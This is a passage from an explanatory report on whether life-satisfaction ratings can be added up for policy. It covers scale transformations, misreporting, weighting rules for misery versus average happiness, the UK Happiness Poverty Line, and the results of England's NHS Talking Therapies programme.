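Robbins doubted the first two in 1932, when nobody had the data to test them. Researchers now have evidence on all three, and none seems strictly true. How much this matters depends on how the government wants to use the numbers.

### Stretching the scale

The best-known objection to treating the steps on a happiness scale as equal comes from the economists Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. They argue that the answers give only an order, so a move from 6 to 7 shows that someone has become happier but not by how much. A researcher could therefore replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order, and doing so can change which of two groups has the higher average.

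In the invented example below, everyone in group A answers 5, while half of group B answer 2 and the other half answer 9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average of the square roots | 2.24 | 2.21 |

Group B has the higher average on the original numbers, but group A has the higher average once the answers are replaced by their square roots. Square roots keep the answers in the same order but shrink the steps near the top of the scale most. The step from 0 to 1 is still 1, while the step from 9 to 10 shrinks to 0.16, so the people who answered 2 lower group B's average by relatively more. Nothing in the answers shows whether the original numbers or their square roots are the right measure of happiness.

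Stretching the scale can't always reverse a result. If group B's members had answered 6 and 9, they would all be above group A on any scale that keeps the answers in the same order. A reversal is possible only when a larger share of group A is above one point on the scale and a larger share of group B is above another.

Bond and Lang think this is almost always the case, even where a survey seems to show otherwise. Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", and each covers a range of feelings. In one of their examples, two groups answer as follows:

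| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A looks happier, but group B is happier on average if happiness follows a bell curve in each group. With the two boundaries between the answers set at 0 and 1, the curves that fit these percentages have an average of −0.18 for group A and −0.14 for group B. Group A's larger share at the top implies that its members are more spread out. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the unhappy people in group A must then be unhappier than those in group B. The survey can't confirm this, because the unhappy people in both groups gave the same answer.

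The general result follows from a formula. If happiness X follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a researcher can stretch the top of the scale by replacing X with e^(cX), where c is any positive number. The average then becomes:

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c grows, the σ² term outweighs the other, so the more spread-out group always ends up ahead. Replacing X with −e^(−cX) stretches the bottom of the scale instead and puts that group behind. One of these transformations can therefore reverse the ranking unless both groups have exactly the same spread, which almost never happens.

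In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) used stretchings they consider plausible to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research. But a researcher who picks a stretching has to apply it to every result and accept all the conclusions that follow. According to the 2014 draft, if happiness has a long tail of very miserable people, economic growth did make Americans happier on average, contrary to Easterlin, and American women became happier relative to men. On the same assumption, Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that helped poor American families move to better-off neighbourhoods, did more good than researchers had reported.

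### How far do people bend it?

A possible reversal matters only if people might really use the scale in that way. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, looked for evidence in people's behaviour. They took about 700,000 survey responses from Britain, Germany and Australia, in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and checked who had moved, separated, changed jobs or been to hospital by the following year.

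Less satisfied people were more likely to do each of these things, and in most cases each step down the scale raised the chance by a similar amount. In an example from Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior*, workers who rated their jobs 2 out of 7 had a 25% chance of quitting, compared with 10% for those who answered 6. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted behaviour better than a set of facts about the person, such as income, education and family, though often by a small margin.

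A straight-line relationship between ratings and quitting doesn't prove that the steps are equal, because the chance of quitting may not rise evenly with dissatisfaction. Bond and Lang had also warned that the size of the steps could depend on which behaviour a researcher uses to measure them. However, Kaiser and Oswald found nearly straight lines for several kinds of behaviour in three countries, which would be a strange coincidence if the steps were very uneven. But their evidence covers particular parts of life, and governments want to add up satisfaction with life as a whole.

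Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, which they revised in June 2026, asked people about the life satisfaction scale directly. In April 2026 they had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States rate their lives from 0 to 10. Each person then arranged the numbers along a line, with 0 and 10 fixed at the ends, to show how large they had taken each step to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven the steps were:

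C = standard deviation of the steps ÷ largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17 after corrections. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few people had a C above 0.5. As a check, Kaiser and Lepinteur had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then give it in ordinary units. C for those height ratings was 0.14.

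By this measure, the square root in the invented example has a C of about 0.25, so it bends the scale more than the average person does. A C of only 0.04, with the right pattern of steps, would be enough to bring the two groups level, because their averages are so close and their answers are spread so differently.

To see how often this happens in real research, Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some stretching of the scale could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates, but stretching within the range they consider plausible, with C up to 0.20, could reverse only about 25%. Almost none of the statistically significant main findings could be reversed within that range, but about 85% of findings that had only just reached significance could lose it. The test is severe because it uses the most damaging pattern of steps for each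 estimate. In practice, people's patterns vary, and some of the differences should cancel out.

Kaiser and Vendrik's *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* also gives a simple test of whether stretching the scale could reverse a result. For each point on the scale, a researcher compares the share of people in each group who scored above it. If the same group has the larger share at every point, stretching the scale cannot reverse the result.

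Bond and Lang would reply that people who give the same answer may still feel differently. This is a serious problem for surveys that offer only three answers, including the American General Social Survey, which has asked about happiness since 1972. The problem seems to matter much less for life satisfaction. When Kaiser and Lepinteur let people place themselves anywhere along a continuous line, they got almost the same results as with separate numbers.

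Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing medians, since stretching the scale doesn't change which group's middle person is happier. But a government can't turn medians into the total that the WELLBY requires.

### One person's 7 and another's

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, people may use different parts of the scale. Suppose Ana uses all of it, while Ben thinks of 5 as terrible and 8 as wonderful. The same improvement might raise Ana's answer by two points and Ben's by less than one. A government that wanted the most WELLBYs for its money would then have a reason to help people like Ana first, even though people like Ben would benefit just as much.

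Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiment can't detect this, because they fixed 0 and 10 at the same places for everyone. Bond and Lang's 2019 tests consistently rejected the assumption that everyone uses the answers in the same way, which suggests that this is a real problem.

Researchers may be able to correct for differences in how people use the scale by describing an imaginary person's life in a few sentences and asking everyone how satisfied that person is. If Ana answers 4 and Ben answers 6, a researcher can adjust their ratings of their own lives to allow for the difference. This works only if both picture the same life and judge their own lives by the standards they apply to a stranger's. Daniel Benjamin and several colleagues have found that people's habits in using scales carry over from one question to another, which makes correction more promising.

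It is also unclear what people have in mind when they answer. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, point out that some researchers treat an answer as a report on the present and others as a judgement of the person's whole life, sometimes with the same data. The choice can greatly change the results. For example, the usual estimate of how much money would make up for unemployment is a one-off sum if answers describe the present, but applies to every year of unemployment if they describe a whole lifetime, which makes the total many times higher.

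The WELLBY treats each answer as describing one person for one year. But a medical student might answer 8 partly because she expects a good career, and a government that adds her later ratings to this one would count the career twice. Similarly, if a father's answer reflects how his children are doing, adding the children's own ratings would count their happiness twice. The phrase "these days" in the standard question helps somewhat with double counting across years, but not across people.

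Benjamin and colleagues support using happiness data in economics, but they think governments will probably need more data and research before basing policy on it.

### Feeling one thing and reporting another

People may also misreport how they feel without wanting to influence policy. A recently widowed man might answer 6 when he feels like a 4, because he is used to telling everyone that he is coping.

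Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) studied this in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, using online surveys of about 1,600 people. They asked people in relationships to imagine breaking up within the next week. People then rated how happy they would feel on a typical day two months later, from 1 to 7, and predicted what they would answer if a survey asked them at that time. Andreoni and colleagues randomized the order of the two questions, and asked other people similar questions about a death or a promotion.

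| Imagined event | Number of people | Expected answer minus expected feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup | 466 | +0.57 |
| Death of a loved one | 240 | +0.49 |
| Promotion | 198 | +0.01 |

People expected to overstate their happiness after the bad events but not after the good one. For breakups, they expected to overstate it by nearly a tenth of the scale. The 90 people who had actually been through a breakup in the previous six months reported a similar gap of 0.61 points when asked to look back.

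These are people's own accounts of how they would misreport, so Andreoni and colleagues tested whether such accounts can be trusted. They asked 202 people to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. The reports averaged 5.59 heads, when honest reports would average about 5. A separate group of 212 people, asked what they would report, averaged 5.57. People can evidently predict their own dishonesty quite well when a little money is at stake. Hiding grief is different from lying for money, so this supports the main result without proving it.

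If the result is right, corrections for scale use won't fix the error, because it depends on what has happened to the person. A government would underestimate the harm of bereavement when comparing it with the benefit of extra income. Misreporting could also make people seem to recover better than they do. People in relationships expected to feel 2.79 on average after a breakup, while those who had recently had one reported 4.23. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that misreporting could explain about 40% of that difference.

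### The same answer, decades apart

Comparisons over long periods also depend on what people think a 10 means. In one common version of the question, Hadley Cantril's ladder, the top step, 10, is "the best possible life for you". As living standards rise, people may imagine a better life at the top. A woman in 2000 might then put herself on the same step as her grandmother did in 1955, even if she is more satisfied with her life. The wellbeing researcher Mark Fabian calls this scale norming. It differs from adaptation, discussed in a later section, in which people's feelings themselves return towards their earlier level.

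Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for changes in how people use the scale by using their ratings of their own past. Suppose people in 1960 rate their lives at 7 on average, and in 1965 they rate their 1960 lives at 6. They are now rating the same lives a point lower, so a researcher could add a point to the 1965 ratings to make them comparable with the 1960 ones. After correcting American data in a similar way, Prati and Senik find that wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, on a par with GDP and health. Easterlin's finding that Americans grew richer without growing happier would then be largely a result of changing standards.

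They give the same explanation for why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction now as before the war. It is hard to believe that Ukrainians' lives are still as good as they were.

The correction's weak point is its reliance on memory. If people remember the past as worse than it was, the correction will show progress that never happened. Prati and Senik give good reason to think that standards shift, but the size of the corrected rise is much less certain.

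### Which comparisons hold up

Randomised trials largely avoid these problems. Because people are assigned to treatment at random, both groups should contain similar numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben, and in a short trial people's standards have little time to change. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that results from trials and natural experiments were harder to reverse than other results with similar statistical support. The main remaining risk is that the treatment changes how people answer, as therapy might.

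Large differences in reported happiness are also fairly reliable. In Gallup data from 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that unemployed people rated their lives lower than otherwise similar people, and that no change in the spacing between the scale's points could reverse this result.

Happiness budgeting depends on the relative size of effects, which is less reliable. Using the same Gallup data, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate that, if the steps on the scale are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps are as uneven as a C of 0.20, their figures imply an amount anywhere from about $187,000 to $312,000. Across nine published studies, the average ratio between the effects of unemployment and income varied more, by a factor of about 2.5.

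Errors of that size would not affect every decision. In the earlier example of a regional authority, counselling produced 500 WELLBYs per £1 million and park repairs 150, so counselling would still come first. But job training, at 300, and rural buses, at 200, could easily change places.

National totals over decades are the least reliable, because they require all three assumptions and small errors can hide the slow changes governments hope to see. The people who answer may also change. Benjamin and colleagues report that only 17% of those approached took part in the UK's official wellbeing survey in early 2023. If average life satisfaction rose by 0.1 points over twenty years, a government could not tell from the total alone whether people's lives had improved, their standards had fallen or a different group had answered.

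## Should governments raise average happiness or reduce misery first?

A government that trusts life satisfaction ratings enough to add them up still has to decide whose gains matter most. A simple sum counts a one-point gain equally, whoever gets it. Many people think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is miserable, and there are several ways to build that into a formula.

Suppose a town of 210 people can afford one of three equally priced policies. Policy A raises 100 people from 8 to 9, B raises 80 others from 3 to 4, and C raises the remaining 30 from 5 to 6.

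| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | S = Σᵢ Wᵢ | +100 | +80 | +30 | A |
| Prioritarian sum, with square roots | S = Σᵢ √Wᵢ | +17.2 | +21.4 | +6.4 | B |
| Worst-off person only | S = min(W₁, …, Wₙ) | 0 | +1 | 0 | B |
| People at 5 or below | N = number with Wᵢ ≤ 5 | 0 | 0 | −30 | C |

Prioritarians give more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is. The general formula is S = Σᵢ f(Wᵢ), where f rises with wellbeing at a decreasing rate. If f is the square root, for example, a step from 3 to 4 counts 1.56 times as much as a step from 8 to 9. A helps 100 people and B helps 80, so B comes out ahead under any weighting that makes this ratio more than 1.25.

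Layard and De Neve give a version with an adjustable weight:

S = Σᵢ (1/λ) Wᵢ^λ, where λ ≤ 1

When λ is 1, this is the plain sum. When λ is 0.5, it ranks policies as the square root does, and lower values give more weight to the worse off. In the town, B ranks above A once λ falls below about 0.75.

The most extreme way to put misery first is to consider only the worst-off person. B is best by this rule because it reaches everyone at 3. If it missed one of them, the lowest rating in town would still be 3, and B would score no better than doing nothing. In a country of millions, somebody will always rate their life at 0, so hardly any policy would raise the lowest rating. The rule is inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, but he applied it to what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, not to happiness.

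Counting people below a line gives the oddest result. C comes out best because the people it helps start just under the line, even though it helps the fewest people and they are better off than those B would help. Lifting someone from 5 to 6 improves the count, but lifting someone from 0 to 5 doesn't change it. The count would even improve if a policy lifted 30 people from 5 to 6 and pushed 80 others down from 3 to 2. Both this count and the worst-off rule also fail one of Layard and De Neve's own conditions for a formula, that the total must rise whenever one person gains and nobody loses.

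A government could avoid most of this by measuring the gap, as economists who study income poverty often do. It would add up how far each person at 5 or below falls short of 6. B closes 80 points of that gap and C closes 30, so B ranks first.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Layard and De Neve support giving extra weight to low ratings with a thought experiment that Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi developed after the Second World War. You choose between two societies of two people each from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person you will be. The ratings are 8 and 2 in one society and 5 and 5 in the other, so the totals are the same. If most people would choose 5 and 5 to avoid the risk of ending up at 2, then a formula for society should give extra weight to low ratings.

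How much extra weight the unhappy should get depends on how cautious people are. Suppose someone can have a life at 5 for certain, or gamble between a life at 10 and a life at 0. A person who cared only about the average result would gamble if the chance of the 10 was above 50%. A person who valued each life by the square root of its score would want at least a 71% chance. Under Layard and De Neve's adjustable formula, anyone who would want more than about 60% should prefer B to A.

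Harsanyi thought that prospects should be judged by their expected utility, which sounds like an argument for the plain sum. Layard and De Neve reply that the two views are compatible if utility means the value people reveal through gambles like this one. A cautious person's utility then rises less with each extra unit of happiness, just as f does.

The weak point is that people have no obvious reason to be cautious about satisfaction itself. They are cautious about money because each extra pound brings them less satisfaction. A person who turns down the gamble may feel that the steps near the bottom of the scale are bigger than those near the top. If so, the square root corrects the measurement, as it might in the previous section, and has nothing to do with fairness. A government that adjusted the ratings for uneven steps and then added a weight based on people's caution could count the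 same thing twice.

The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer would stay with the plain sum of satisfaction. According to Layard and De Neve, one reason is that giving extra weight to gains by less happy people goes too far from what could be objectively measured, even in principle. But this objection also applies to the plain sum, because surveys of life satisfaction can't establish whether a step from 3 to 4 should count the same as a step from 8 to 9, 1.25 times as much, or 1.56 times as much. The plain sum does have the advantages that its total is an amount of satisfaction and that officials can't adjust the weights to get the answer they want.

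Layard and De Neve accept that the choice is partly ethical and that people will always disagree about it. They recommend calculating the unweighted sum of happiness first, then checking how much different weights would change the result.

### Popper's case for relieving suffering first

Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence* (1948), went further than the prioritarians. He wanted governments to fight concrete evils such as poverty, disease and illiteracy, and to leave happiness to "our private endeavours". He thought people could agree fairly easily on which evils were the most urgent, because those who suffer from them can describe them to others. In his view, people know an ideal society only from dreams, so they can't settle disagreements about it by argument. He feared that they would turn to force instead, and sacrifice one generation for the happiness of a later one.

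The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls Popper's view negative utilitarianism and describes a further argument from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper held that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another's pain.

If Popper was right, the town shouldn't choose A while B is available, even if A helped a million people. The prioritarian formula doesn't go that far, because enough small gains to happy people can always outweigh a large gain to a miserable one. Popper's view is hard to accept if taken strictly, because a town could never build a swimming pool if it expected one person to be badly hurt there, however many people would enjoy it. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who wanted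 only to minimize suffering should kill everyone painlessly.

Smart's objection is decisive against negative utilitarianism as a complete theory of morality, but Popper was mainly giving advice about politics. That advice is sensible, since governments know much more about curing diseases than about making contented people happier. But it gives little support to a happiness target, because Popper wanted to attack known evils directly, for example with hospitals and a minimum income. His point about easy agreement works well for hunger but less well for a comfortable, healthy man who rates his life at 4, because people may disagree about what is wrong and whether the state can help.

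### Counting unpleasant time

Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three colleagues proposed measuring misery in hours. Their U-index is the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state, meaning that their strongest feeling at the time is a negative one:

U = hours when the strongest feeling is negative ÷ total hours

Suppose a woman describes how she felt during 16 waking hours. Impatience was her strongest feeling during a two-hour commute, and frustration during two hours at work. Her U-index is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. If a new train line saved her an hour of commuting and she spent it happily with friends, her U-index would fall to 19%.

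The U-index avoids much of the trouble with comparing different people's scales. The woman only has to know whether she felt more impatient than happy, and her 4 for impatience doesn't have to mean the same as anyone else's. The economist William Nordhaus objected that even this is impossible, because feelings have no natural zero or unit. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues answered in *Rejoinder* (2009) that if people can tell which of two pains is worse, they can probably also tell whether a situation is more painful than pleasant. For example, a jogger in considerable pain may still find the run more pleasant than painful, until he sprains an ankle. This is a good answer, though it assumes that each person uses the rating scale the same way for pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

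The U-index still has serious gaps. It counts an hour of agony the same as an hour of mild boredom, so a drug that turned agony into a dull ache might not change the figure. Counting people below a line has the same flaw. The index also leaves out meaning and fulfilment, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. They found that looking after children is particularly unpleasant while people are doing it. A government that cared only about the U-index would have a reason to encourage parents to spend less time with their children, which few parents would want.

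### The UK's Happiness Poverty Line

The World Wellbeing Movement, which campaigns for governments to give wellbeing more priority, defines people who rate their life satisfaction at 5 or below as under its Happiness Poverty Line and those who answer 9 or 10 as "flourishing". *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (Cotofan, 2026) applies both definitions to official survey data from April 2011 to March 2025.

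| Year | Average life satisfaction | Below the Happiness Poverty Line | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.42 | 16% | 26% |
| 2015 | 7.61 | 12% | 29% |
| 2019 | 7.71 | 11% | 31% |
| 2020 | 7.66 | 11% | 30% |
| 2021 | 7.39 | 15% | 24% |
| 2022 | 7.54 | 12% | 26% |
| 2023 | 7.45 | 13% | 24% |
| 2024 | 7.46 | 13% | 25% |
| 2025 | 7.51 | 12% | 26% |

Average satisfaction rose every year from 2012 to 2019, then fell sharply during the pandemic. By 2025 it had regained just over a third of what it lost between 2019 and 2021. The share of people below the line had risen by four percentage points and then fallen by three, though these figures are rounded. A minister could fairly call this a substantial recovery if they cared mainly about misery, but not if they cared about the average.

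The measure also affects which places look worst. London had the lowest average in 2025, at 7.41, partly because only 22% of Londoners were flourishing. But 12% of Londoners were below the line, which was no higher than the national figure. Wales and the North West had slightly higher averages, but 14% of their people were below the line. A government trying to raise the average might start with London, while one trying to reduce the number below the line might start with Wales. Northern Ireland did best on both measures, with an average of 7.81 and 9% below the line.

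### What accounts for most misery?

Clark, Flèche, Layard and two colleagues (2017) used large surveys to compare possible causes of misery in *The Key Determinants of Happiness and Misery*, which draws on a draft of their book *The Origins of Happiness* (2018). They defined misery as the lowest levels of life satisfaction in each survey, and estimated how much it would fall if a government could remove one problem and leave everything else unchanged. For example, Americans who had ever been diagnosed with depression or anxiety were 10.7 percentage points more likely to be miserable than otherwise similar people. About 22% of Americans had been diagnosed, so removing the problem would cut the share of Americans in misery by 0.107 × 22, or 2.35 percentage points.

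The British figures below come from people born in 1970, surveyed at 34 and 42.

| Problem removed | Fall in misery, US (points) | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or anxiety | 2.35 | 2.06 | 2.17 |
| Having no partner | 1.46 | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| Poverty | 1.71 | 1.32 | 0.75 |
| Physical illness (worst fifth) | 0.54 | 1.94 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Low education | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
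| Total in misery (% of people) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

As the book claims, mental illness accounts for more misery in Britain, the US and Australia than poverty, unemployment or physical illness does. Clark, Fleche and colleagues (2016) go further in *Origins of happiness*, an article about the book, and claim that abolishing depression and anxiety would reduce misery as much as abolishing the other three together. That is true in Britain and nearly true in the US, but not in Australia, where the other three add up to 3.55 points and mental illness accounts for 2.06.

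The results may also be partly circular, because feeling depressed and being dissatisfied with life are partly the same thing. Clark and colleagues tried to avoid this by counting only people who had received a diagnosis or seen a doctor. Another British survey recorded only symptoms, and its estimate for mental illness was 4.10 points, nearly twice as high. Using diagnoses probably reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because unhappy people are more likely to see a doctor. Misery can also lead to depression or the end of a relationship, so preventing either might help less than the table suggests.

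Given these findings, the choice of rule matters less than it does in the town example. The factors that explain average satisfaction also explain misery, in roughly the same order. In the American data, the standardized effect of mental illness was 0.21 on life satisfaction and 0.19 on misery, and the effect of income was 0.16 and 0.12. The gap was larger for having a partner, at 0.34 and 0.19. A government would therefore look at much the same problems under either rule.

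The cost of reducing misery varies widely with the method. Clark and colleagues very roughly estimate that keeping one more British person out of misery costs £10,000 a year through treatment for depression and anxiety, £30,000 through help for the unemployed, £100,000 through physical health care and £180,000 through raising people above the poverty line. These figures count only people kept out of misery. They leave out the benefit to poor people who were not miserable to begin with, so they probably understate the value of poverty relief. Even so, counting benefits differently is unlikely to eliminate the eighteenfold difference between poverty relief and treatment for depression and anxiety.

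Weighting can change the order of policies that are closer together. In the London School of Economics ratios, the average road scheme ranked above job support for people with severe mental illness, at £3 against £1.70. Job support would overtake the roads if a gain to its clients counted about 1.8 times as much as a gain to drivers. If drivers start at 8, square-root weighting counts a client's gain 1.56 times as much as a driver's when the client starts at 3, and 1.85 times as much when the client starts at 2, so the order depends on how miserable the clients are. Apprenticeships, at £14, would stay ahead of both.

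The choice of rule matters most in deciding whom to help with a given problem. A clinic with one free place might be able to raise one patient's happiness from 5 to 6 or another's from 2 to 4. It should treat the first patient under the Happiness Poverty Line, but the second under the plain sum or any prioritarian formula.

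## Did England's talking therapies programme deliver what was promised?

England has offered free psychological therapy nationwide since 2008. The programme is the largest test so far of a policy that happiness researchers recommended. Layard campaigned for it with David Clark, a psychologist known for his work on anxiety. According to *Access, accountability, and the proliferation of psychological therapy*, the two met at a British Academy event in 2003 and later won support in the Department of Health and Downing Street.

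The programme's advocates predicted that about half of patients would recover and that the Treasury would get its money back within two years. About half of patients do recover, by the programme's own measure, but the savings look much smaller than they predicted.

### The case for spending £750

In a report for the prime minister's Strategy Unit, Layard argued that Britain had reduced unemployment and should make mental illness "the next priority target for action", as Community Care reported. The Labour Party promised more therapy in its 2005 manifesto. In June 2006 every copy of the *Observer* newspaper came with a pamphlet by Layard's group, the Centre for Economic Performance's *The depression report* (2006), which said that treatment would "cost the taxpayer nothing". It called for 10,000 new therapists in 250 services, according to Times Higher Education's *What's a smile worth?*

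At the time about 16% of British adults had depression or an anxiety disorder, and only a quarter of them were in treatment, mostly with medication. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, recommended cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In CBT, patients learn to question negative thoughts and change the habits that go with them. But the NHS had too few therapists to follow this advice.

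*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Psychological Therapy* (Layard, Clark and colleagues, 2007) puts the cost of a course of about ten sessions at £750. Of every 100 people who start, 82 stay with it, and 61% of those recover within four months. But 22% of those who stay would have recovered without help, so therapy adds 32 recoveries for every 100 people who start.

82 × (0.61 − 0.22) = 32

Layard and colleagues expected each treated person to have 6.5 extra healthy months over the next two years, after allowing for some patients relapsing and some untreated people getting better.

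They then estimated how much the Treasury would save. Among people with these conditions, 38% received incapacity benefit or income support, compared with 8% of people without them. Illness might not explain the whole 30-point gap, so they attributed only 60% of it, or 18 points, to illness. Each month that someone spent on benefits instead of working cost the Treasury £750 in payments and lost tax.

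6.5 healthy months × 0.18 = 1.17 fewer months on benefits
1.17 months × £750 = about £900 saved

By the same method, they expected about one extra month of work per person over two years, equivalent to raising the employment rate by 4 percentage points. They added £300, which they called a guess, for savings elsewhere in the NHS. They calculated that therapy would still pay for itself over five years if the effect on employment were half as large. With 800,000 people in treatment each year, they expected 160,000 fewer people on benefits by 2016.

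The 60% is the least certain number in the calculation. Layard and colleagues defended it with an American study in which patients who recovered from depression were 15 percentage points more likely to work than those who didn't. That was close to the 14 points Layard's team had assumed. But people who recover may differ in other ways from people who don't, so this study too could overstate how much recovery affects work.

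### Two pilots and a national service

The government first paid for two pilots, which opened in 2006 in Doncaster, Yorkshire, and Newham, east London. Both used stepped care, in which people with milder problems begin with the least intensive treatment likely to help, such as a self-help workbook and regular calls from a trained coach. If they don't improve, they move up to sessions with a CBT therapist. People with severe depression or post-traumatic stress disorder should go straight to a therapist.

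Clark, Layard and colleagues (2009), in *Improving access to psychological therapy*, reported on the first thirteen months.

| | Doncaster | Newham |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who finished after at least two sessions | 1,654 | 249 |
| Average total contact | 2.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Share who had CBT with a specialist therapist | 3% | 74% |
| Ill for more than two years | 34% | 61% |
| Recovered by last session | 56% | 55% |

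Doncaster got about the same recovery rate as Newham using much less therapist time, although its patients had generally been ill for a shorter time. But it rarely moved patients up to more intensive treatment. Of the roughly 650 who were still ill after their last low-intensity session, only 25 went on to CBT within the service.

In October 2007 the government announced a national programme, Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, which the NHS now calls NHS Talking Therapies. It had £309 million for its first three years to train up to 3,600 therapists. According to *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* (Clark, 2011), the government expected half of patients to recover and 25,000 fewer people to be on sick pay or benefits.

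### What counts as recovery?

Patients fill in two short questionnaires at every session. The PHQ-9 measures depression from 0 to 27, and the clinical range starts at 10. The GAD-7 measures anxiety from 0 to 21, and the clinical range starts at 8. A patient counts as ill if either score is in its clinical range, and as recovered only when neither is.

Suppose a woman has these scores:

| | First session | Last session | Clinical range |
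|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 17 | 8 | 10 or more |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 13 | 6 | 8 or more |

She counts as recovered because both of her last scores are below the clinical range. She also shows "reliable improvement", meaning that her scores have fallen by more than could easily be due to chance. Patients who meet both conditions count as reliably recovered.

If her last anxiety score had been 9, she would have improved reliably but not recovered. Another patient might start at 10 for depression and 7 for anxiety, and finish at 9 and 7. He would count as recovered after improving by one point, though hardly anyone would call that a cure. A recovery rate therefore has the same flaw as the Happiness Poverty Line.

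The national target is for 50% of patients to recover. NHS England, which runs the health service, leaves out people who were below both cut-offs at the start. For May 2026 the sum was:

24,704 recovered ÷ (50,884 finished − 2,136 not ill at the start) = 50.7%

The newest annual figures come from NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026).

| April 2025 to March 2026 | |
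|---|---|
| Referrals | 1.81 million |
| Referrals that led to a first appointment | 1.17 million |
| Finished courses of treatment | 674,683 |
| Average number of sessions | 8.6 |
| Recovery rate | 50.1% |

In June 2026, NHS England counted 48.1% of patients as reliably recovered and 68.5% as reliably improved. The target for reliable improvement is 68%.

The programme took years to reach this level. *Accessibility and efficiency of mental health services* gives a recovery rate of 42.8% for 2012–13, when about 140,000 people finished treatment, and 52.1% for 2018–19, when about 580,000 did. The rate has changed little since then.

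### Would patients have recovered anyway?

People tend to ask for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few months later without it. The routine figures have no control group, so the 50% includes these people.

Clark and colleagues tried to separate the effect of therapy from recovery that would have happened without it by looking at how long patients had been ill. In other studies, 50% to 70% of people with a recent problem recovered within months under ordinary care from a family doctor. Among people who had been ill for longer than six months, only 5% to 20% recovered without proper treatment. In both pilots, 52% of patients who had been ill that long recovered, which suggests that therapy helped many of them. Clark and colleagues accepted that they couldn't tell whether it had helped patients who had been ill for less than six months.

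Waiting lists later provided a much better test. *Talking Therapy* (Oparina, Krekel and Srisuma, 2024) used records of over a million patients who started treatment between April 2016 and December 2018. Services take people in the order they apply, so how long they wait depends mostly on how busy the local service is, not on how ill they are. The researchers compared people who had completed treatment with people who spent the same period waiting for it. Treatment lowered depression scores by about 5.1 points and anxiety scores by about 4.8.

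In Doncaster, average scores had fallen by 8.3 and 7.1 points from first session to last. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests about a third of the raw improvement would have happened anyway. The rest is still a large effect. Oparina and colleagues also found that disabled patients and people in poorer areas gained less, which matters to a government that wants to help the most miserable first.

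### Dropout and relapse

PoliticsHome pointed out that only 38% of referrals in 2021–22 ended in a finished course of treatment. The share in 2025–26 was 37%. If half of the patients who finished treatment recovered, the programme produced roughly 320,000 recoveries from 1.81 million referrals, or fewer than one in five.

But many of the others never began treatment. In Doncaster, 877 of the 3,102 people who seemed suitable and whose cases had closed never had a session, and another 571 came once. Some needed a different service, such as debt counselling, and some agreed with staff that they needed no more help. The recovery rate includes some people who dropped out, because the NHS counts a course as finished after two treatment sessions and uses the patient's latest scores.

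Collecting scores at every session makes this possible, which matters because a service that relied on occasional forms would look better than it was. The pilots also used a longer questionnaire that patients completed only occasionally. Most patients in Doncaster never filled in the final one, and in both places those who skipped it had generally improved less.

There is much less evidence on relapse. Clark and colleagues contacted former patients about ten months after treatment. Among those who replied, the recovery rate had fallen from 56% to 50% in Doncaster and from 57% to 42% in Newham. Only 51% of those contacted in Doncaster and 36% in Newham replied. The Doncaster respondents had finished treatment with slightly better depression scores than other patients, so the true decline may be larger. The waiting-list study can't provide a long-term comparison, because people on the list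 soon get treatment themselves. Layard and colleagues allowed for relapse in their calculation, but they based the relapse pattern for depression on a small study.

### Does the target distort the figures?

A recovery target gives staff a reason to improve patients' scores rather than their health, a problem that a later section discusses for happiness indices. Influencing the scores would not be hard in a service like Doncaster's, where coaches read the questions over the phone and typed in the answers themselves. A therapist could encourage a patient who was about to score 10 to settle for 9, or close the case after a good week. A manager could favour people with mild problems, who need to improve less to count as recovered. Patients might also understate their symptoms to avoid disappointing a therapist they like.

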